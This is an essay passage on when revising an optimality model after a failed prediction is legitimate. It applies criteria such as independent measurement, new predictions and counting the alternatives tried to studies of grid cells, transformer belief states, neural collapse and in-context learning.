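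Suppose the original prey model is exactly right for ten species and the small discrepancies are measurement error of known size. A modeller who gives each species its own adjustment can fit all ten measurements perfectly. This raises the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 5 on average. But on a second set of measurements from the same species, the adjusted model's log-likelihood is on average 5 lower than the original's, because the adjustments fit the errors in the first set. Akaike's information criterion, which Hitchcock and Sober discuss, subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each adjustable number. The penalty for ten adjustments is therefore 10, which exceeds the gain of 5, so the original model scores better on average. A revision that multiplied the measured danger from predators by one common factor would have a penalty of only 1.

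On this view, accommodation is not a fault in itself. If a modeller shows that the fit is good enough to justify the added parameters, we have no further reason to prefer a prediction. Whether the model came before or after the data matters mainly when we can't see how the modeller arrived at it. Overfitting can unfairly favour optimality, but it can also count unfairly against it, as in Orzack and Sober's test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Peter Godfrey-Smith observed that a model with genetics or chance added is usually more complex than one with selection alone, and more complex models usually fit better. A better fit for the complex model is therefore not enough to show that selection was insufficient.

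### Four questions about a revision

The biological cases and the philosophers' criteria suggest four questions to ask about any change to an optimality model:

1. Did anyone measure the new constraint independently of the failed prediction?
2. Does the revised model apply to the cases that already fitted, and does it still fit them?
3. Does it predict something new that could turn out to be false?
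4. How many alternatives did the modeller try?

For the honeybees, the answer to the first question is yes, since Neukirch's measurements of lifetime flight came three years before the revised model. A biologist could measure the guarding constraint by recording how long parents stay away and how often predators attack unguarded nests. For a neural network, the question is easier to answer but rules out fewer revisions. The code lists the width, the weight decay and dozens of other settings, so a modeller can nearly always find a real fact to add. The modeller also needs independent evidence that the fact had the claimed effect. For instance, before saying that weight decay explains a mismatch, a modeller should calculate how much the decay could have changed the weights in the time available.

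The second question helps identify constraints that have been added only where the model failed. If nest guarding limits the prey size of one species, it should also limit that of other species in equal danger, including those that seemed to fit the original model. A modeller who leaves those species out has in effect given each species its own adjustment. The efficiency model does better because it also predicts a full crop when the hive is 50 seconds away and the flowers are 8 seconds apart or less, as the simpler model correctly did.

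The prediction in the third question has to differ from what the old model and the data from the failed prediction already implied. Predicting that another sample of the same birds will bring home prey of the same size tests only whether the first measurement was accurate. Predicting a change in the opposite direction, like the effect of a longer flight on guarding birds, is much more useful, because that change would be unlikely under the old model and a modeller can't produce it by adjusting the time limit afterwards.

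The answer to the fourth question determines how impressive a fit should be. Suppose a modeller tries twenty wrong constraints, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting the mismatch by accident. The probability that at least one will fit is 88%, and on average two will. If those that fit must then pass a new test with the same 10% chance of accidental success, an average of only 0.2 will pass both. If the modeller reports only the constraint that worked, its fit will seem to have had a 10% chance of happening by accident, even though at least one of the twenty was likely to fit.

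## Network cases in which the model was changed after a mismatch

The four questions also apply to models of neural networks. Four cases have enough published history to test the questions on: grid cells, belief states, deep neural collapse and in-context learning. For grid cells and neural collapse, later work showed that some claims were too broad. For belief states and in-context learning, researchers replaced an ideal solution with one that better matched what transformers do, though nobody had to withdraw a prediction.

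### Grid cells and the shape of the target

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, part of the mammalian brain. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches one of many regularly spaced points. The pattern is called hexagonal because every point has six nearest neighbours. *Place cells*, in the nearby hippocampus, fire in only one or a few places. A popular explanation is that grid cells are for *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

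In 2018 two groups reported grid cells in networks they had trained to path integrate. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", but their patterns were irregular. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, the other group, found square lattices.

In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explained the mismatch by what the networks had to output. In their setup, a network receives the animal's velocity and has to produce the activity of simulated place cells. They tried two shapes for the place cells' responses, with three architectures:

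- With a broad bump (a Gaussian), the networks learned square lattices.
- With a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values, they learned irregular patterns.
- With the same surround, and hidden units that could not go below zero, they learned hexagonal lattices.

One of the three architectures did no path integration at all. It received place-cell activity as its input and still learned the same patterns.

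The derivation resembles that of the linear autoencoder. If $P$ contains the target activities at every position, $G$ the hidden activities and $W$ the output weights, the objective is

$$\|P-GW\|^2,$$

and the best $G$ spans the leading principal directions of the targets. When the place cells cover the arena evenly, these directions are approximately plane waves, and the importance of a wave depends only on its wavelength. The best waves therefore share a wavelength but can run in any direction. Requiring nonnegative activity favours combinations of three waves at 120 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

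The wavelength depends on the target. Suppose the negative surround is twice as wide as the central bump, whose width is $\sigma$, and the bump is $r$ times as high as the surround. A wave that completes $k/2\pi$ cycles per metre then has a strength in the targets proportional to

$$e^{-u}-\frac{4}{r}\,e^{-4u},\qquad u=\tfrac12\sigma^2k^2.$$

With $r=4$, the bump and the surround have equal volumes and cancel at $k=0$. For a bump 12 cm wide, the strongest waves are then about 78 cm long. With $r=1$, the strength is $-3$ at $k=0$ and never more than 0.3 at the shorter wavelengths where it is positive, so the longest waves dominate and the theory predicts no hexagonal lattice.

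This difference mattered in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), in which Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained over 11,000 networks to path integrate. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 cm, but few developed grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if a single unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry. Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian bumps did not develop lattices. The target that worked was a *difference of softmaxes*, which normalizes the bump and the surround separately so that they have equal totals, as with $r=4$. The earlier papers had described a bump and a surround of equal height ($r=1$), but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, they found no grids.

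They then varied the heights. According to the formula above, lattices are possible in their 2.2-metre-wide arena for $r$ between about 3 and 13. As predicted, no lattices appeared outside the range that Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, but most networks inside it didn't develop them either. In a dense search of 1,086 runs, only one did better than the networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. It had $r\approx3.57$, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

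Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids appear exactly when their theory predicts them. They attributed the failures with differences of Gaussians to the critics' error in normalizing the targets, and reported that such targets reliably produce grids. The formula can't settle this, because it depends only on the ratio of the heights, and the critics' search included ratios that satisfy it. If normalization still caused the failures, the absolute height of the targets must matter too, and the theory needs another condition.

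Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the targets, not path integration, and disputed how robust the grids are. The reply's sweep covered bump widths only from 11 to 13 cm, while the critics had found that grids could disappear over a range of 8 to 20 cm. They repeated their sweep with networks as large as those in the reply and got the same result. Code released in defence of Gaussian targets produced square lattices, but it used *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, at a rate of 50%. With less dropout the lattices disappeared, and the network still path integrated well.

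The 2019 paper already states that the patterns depend sensitively on the target's shape. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) lists only path integration and nonnegative firing in the relevant highlight, but the summary on the same page also calls centre-surround outputs essential. Someone who read only the highlights would expect grids to develop in far more networks than they do.

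The answers to the four questions depend on whether the model describes the networks or the brain. The revision does fairly well as a model of the networks. The target is in the code, the theory explains the hexagonal patterns and the earlier square and irregular ones, and it correctly predicted a region where lattices don't form. Its prediction for the remaining region is in dispute.

The revision has much weaker support as an explanation of the brain's grid cells. The non-negativity constraint is sound, because firing rates can't be negative. But the centre-surround target doesn't match real place cells, which have no inhibitory surround, vary in width and often fire in several places. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared the theory's two assumptions about place cells with biological data and found that neither is likely to hold.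 When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells mixed widths and several fields each, the networks tracked position equally well but had no grid cells. The brain also has several groups of grid cells, whose spacings differ by factors of 1.2 to 1.5, whereas almost every network trained with the centre-surround target had a single group, with a spacing set by the width of the target.

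The number of alternatives matters here too. A reviewer of the survey *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* objected that such studies search for the function of grid cells and for parameters that produce them at the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from path-integrating networks without already knowing about them. Path integration is still relevant, though. According to the survey (2026), objectives that reward only an efficient code for position can produce hexagonal cells, but their axes don't line up as they do in the brain until path integration is added.

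### Belief states and the limits of attention

The second case starts with a successful prediction. Suppose a source moves at random between several hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. Together, the probabilities are called a *belief state*. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens would represent these belief states. They found the predicted geometry in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and could read it out with a linear map.

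This representation contains more information than predicting the next token requires. Two beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, and the transformers represented the geometry of the beliefs themselves.

The ideal observer's solution doesn't explain how a transformer computes it. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, whereas an attention layer looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it finds. A small example shows the conflict. Let the source have two states, A and B, and stay in its current state 90% of the time. In state A it emits the token *a* with probability 70% and *b* otherwise, and in state B the reverse. Let $q$ be the probability of A minus the probability of B, and let $x$ be $1$ for the token *a* and $-1$ for *b*. The exact update is

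$$q_{\text{new}}=\frac{0.8\,q+0.4\,x}{1+0.32\,q\,x}.$$

The denominator multiplies the new token by a belief that depends on all the earlier ones. A single head in the first layer can't easily do this if it adds a fixed contribution for each token, weighted by distance. Without the denominator, the update becomes a sum in which a token $d$ steps back contributes $0.4\times0.8^d\,x$. The two agree after one token and then separate:

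| Tokens seen | Exact $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *aa* | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| *aaa* | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| *aaaa* | 0.81 | 1.18 |

The last sum is above 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. A layer that computes the sum therefore has a different geometry, because it contains points that no set of exact beliefs would.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction to include the limits of attention. They tested the modified theory on transformers trained on a family of hidden Markov models, which are sources of the type just described. They report that it predicts the geometry of the transformers' representations in detail, as well as which earlier tokens the heads attend to, the vectors that represent those tokens,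 and the vectors that a head adds to the residual stream when it attends to them.

The constraint has good independent support, because the attention equation is part of the architecture and applies whatever geometry the network learns. The revision can also be consistent with the 2024 result, since later parts of a network can correct an approximate sum. The revised model makes predictions about attention as well as geometry. In the two-state example, it predicts that the weight on a token should fall by 20% with each step back, a figure derived from the source alone. If a modeller had merely adjusted the theory to match a picture of the activations, there would be no reason to expect it to get that figure right.

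Piotrowski and colleagues had some freedom in choosing the approximation, because "Bayesian updating within the limits of attention" could mean several things. It could mean dropping the denominator, as above, or finding the sum that is closest to the exact belief on average. The detailed match with the attention pattern makes it less likely that they picked an approximation that happened to fit.

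A source that usually switches state would be a harder test. If it stays in the same state only 10% of the time, the factor 0.8 becomes $-0.8$, and the contributions of earlier tokens have to alternate in sign. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head that adds a fixed vector for each token can't compute the sum. The transformer should need at least two heads or some other mechanism.

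### Deep neural collapse and the penalty on rank

Late in a classifier's training, the last hidden layer often responds almost identically to all examples of a class, and the class averages spread out symmetrically. Researchers call this *neural collapse*, and *deep neural collapse* when it also appears in earlier layers. They usually derive it from the *deep unconstrained features model*, which treats the activity entering the last few layers as free variables, as though the earlier layers could produce any features, and puts an L2 penalty on these features and on the weights.

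Deep neural collapse has been proved optimal in this model for linear networks, networks with two layers, and classification into two classes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied nonlinear networks with more layers and classes and found that collapse is not optimal there, because solutions of lower rank have a smaller penalty.

A ten-class example shows where the saving comes from. Under collapse, each class has its own direction in every layer, so each matrix can be a 10-by-10 identity matrix, with a squared size of 10.

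Five neurons can represent up to ten classes if each class has a different pair of active neurons. A neuron in a later layer can detect one class's pair with weights of $\tfrac12$ from the two neurons in the pair and $-\tfrac12$ from the other three. Its input is 1 for that class, 0 for a class that shares one active neuron with it, and $-1$ for a class that shares none. The ReLU turns the $-1$ into 0, so each class activates only its own neuron, as it would after collapse.

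The layers before that step have to carry only five numbers, so their matrices can be 5-by-5 identities with a squared size of 5. Three matrices are larger: the features have a squared size of 20, the recognizing layer 12.5 and the output layer 10. If we count the features as a matrix and penalize all $M$ matrices equally, the best way of scaling them against each other gives an average penalty of

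$$5\times20^{1/M}.$$

| Matrices | Collapse | Pairs of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.8 |

Both networks produce exactly the right output, so with a weak penalty, the one with smaller weights is better. Collapse is better than this alternative with four matrices and worse with five or more. Other low-rank arrangements may be better still.

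Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank structure in solutions that gradient descent reached, both in the simplified model and on real data. But Zangrando and colleagues cite experiments in which collapse occurs in the intermediate layers of trained networks, so it isn't just an artefact of the earlier proofs. Their own four-layer networks also had the rank that collapse predicts. By the calculation above, four matrices may be too few for the pair code to have an advantage.

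Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, tried to explain why neural collapse appears so often even when it isn't optimal. They first proved that collapse is not generally optimal with cross-entropy either, so the problem isn't specific to squared error. With cross-entropy, the number of non-negligible singular values at a global minimum stays below a fixed bound as the network gets deeper. They then showed that collapse is more common in the loss landscape than other stationary configurations, and argued that this is why training often leads to it.

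A rough count shows how a high-rank solution can be more common even though its penalty is larger. In a layer of 64 neurons without ReLUs, the possible choices of ten perpendicular directions form a set with 585 dimensions, compared with 305 for five directions, so there are many more ways to arrange the high-rank solution. A larger set of solutions doesn't always attract more training runs, so the count supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

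These two revisions changed different parts of the model. Súkeník and colleagues kept the objective and the solution concept and applied them to larger networks. The depth, the number of classes and the penalty are in the training code, and they had nothing to fit. The new analysis doesn't contradict the older proofs for two layers or two classes, and its prediction of lower rank could have failed in the experiments. Because the result is a proof, they also had little opportunity to try alternatives until one fitted.

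Garrod and Keating changed the solution concept from the global minimum to the most common stationary configuration. This explains why collapse persists, but the persistence was already known. If every mismatch with the global minimum could be attributed to the landscape, the model would no longer exclude much. Their argument is less open to this objection because they calculated how common the configurations are instead of inferring it from the trained networks. It could also yield a new prediction. In the count above, the two sets differ by $5d-40$ dimensions for a layer of $d$ neurons. If this difference matters, wider networks should end in collapse more often at the same depth and penalty.

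### In-context learning and the price of complexity

*In-context learning* is a network's ability to infer a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. To study it, researchers train transformers on sequences that each come from one task in a fixed pool. Two natural strategies are to use a *memorizing* predictor, which infers which task in the pool produced the sequence, or a *generalizing* predictor, which allows for any task in the broader distribution that the pool came from.

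Memorizing almost always gives the lower training loss, because every training sequence comes from the pool. But a transformer may first behave like the generalizing predictor and only later like the memorizing one. If the pool is diverse enough, it can keep generalizing for a long time. A model that predicts the transformer will use the strategy with the lowest training loss is therefore wrong for much of training.

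Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), added a preference for simple strategies. They treat training as though it were collecting evidence about which predictor to use. After $N$ steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power $\beta$. The transformer's behaviour should be a mixture of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. At first the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalizes. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss counts for more, and eventually the transformer memorizes. The predictors' losses can be calculated without looking at the transformer, but $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to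 its behaviour.

Three adjustable numbers are few for a model that covers many combinations of training time and pool size, and the fit constrains how these two variables combine. The switch should happen when the odds are equal, at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\Delta K^\beta$ grows roughly as $D^\beta$, where $D$ is the pool size, because a memorizing predictor has to store every task. With the illustrative values $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.9$, $N^*$ grows at least as $D^{1.5}$, so doubling the pool makes the switch take at least 2.8 times as long. It should take longer still because $\Delta L$ shrinks as the pool comes to resemble the full distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues derived the new prediction that the delay grows faster than in proportion to pool size, and they observed this. They also found that the boundary between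 the two kinds of behaviour lies where the model gives the two equal odds, and that the model captured the effects of changing context length and task dimension.

The result on network width is a less convincing test. Transformers with wider *MLP layers*, the ordinary neuron layers between the attention layers, memorized more. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled this with a $\beta$ that falls exponentially with width. It makes sense that complicated strategies are penalized less in a larger network, but the model didn't predict by how much. Allowing a different $\beta$ for each width makes the model easier to fit, as would allowing a separate time limit for each species in a model of nesting birds. A fairer test would be to fit the exponential to some widths and use it to predict the transformer's behaviour at another.

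Complexity is also harder to establish independently than depth or weight decay, because no line in the training code sets $\beta$. The preference for simplicity might come from the weight penalty, small starting weights, or the order in which gradient descent learns things, and a fitted $\beta$ doesn't distinguish these causes.

A limit on capacity could explain some of the same behaviour. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four Bayesian predictors as the pool grows. With exact inference and unlimited memory, one of the memorizing predictors has a lower loss than its generalizing counterpart. The paper notes that the limits of the architecture could reverse this order for large pools. In that case, restricting the feasible set to predictors that fit in the network would make the generalizing solution optimal under the plain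 loss, without a penalty on complexity.

Long training runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If a network of fixed width generalizes and then switches to memorizing the same pool, it must have had the capacity to memorize it all along, so a capacity limit can't explain the delay. If the network keeps generalizing however long it trains, and a wider network memorizes, a capacity limit is the better explanation. Both explanations could be right for different pool sizes.

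### Where the changes came from

The cases differ most in how the modellers arrived at the change:

| Case | Change | Origin | Test beyond the original mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | Centre-surround target | Chosen by experimenters | Lattices absent where predicted; presence disputed |
| | Nonnegative units | Known fact about neurons | Hexagonal lattices in several architectures |
| Belief states | Limits of attention | Derived from the architecture | Attention patterns and token vectors |
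| Neural collapse | More layers and classes | Derived from the stated objective | Low rank after gradient descent |
| | Frequency in the landscape | Derived from the stated objective | Effect of width not yet tested here |
| In-context learning | Preference for simplicity | Assumed, with a fitted strength | Longer delay for larger pools |

The belief-state and low-rank results are the strongest of these revisions. In both, the change follows from a fact that the modeller couldn't adjust, and it led to predictions about quantities that weren't involved in the original mismatch. The preference for simplicity in in-context learning is the next strongest. It uses fitted numbers, but it also led to a prediction about timing that the fit didn't guarantee. Using the $L_{2,3}$ norm for modular addition is a different kind of choice, since Morwani and colleagues made it partly for mathematical convenience.

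Checking that a constraint is in the training code isn't enough, as the grid cell networks show. Their difference-of-softmaxes target was in the code, and anyone modelling those networks has to include it. But the experimenters could have chosen a different one, and most of the alternatives Schaeffer and colleagues tried produced networks that path integrate without grid cells. Attention, by contrast, was part of the transformer long before anyone used it to explain the geometry of belief states.

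The reason for choosing a setting matters when the network is meant to explain another system, such as a brain, because the setting then needs support from that system. It doesn't matter for a model of the network alone. Recordings of place cells could provide this support. If networks trained to reproduce the cells' actual responses, including their irregular widths and multiple fields, developed hexagonal grids, the target would no longer be the modeller's choice.
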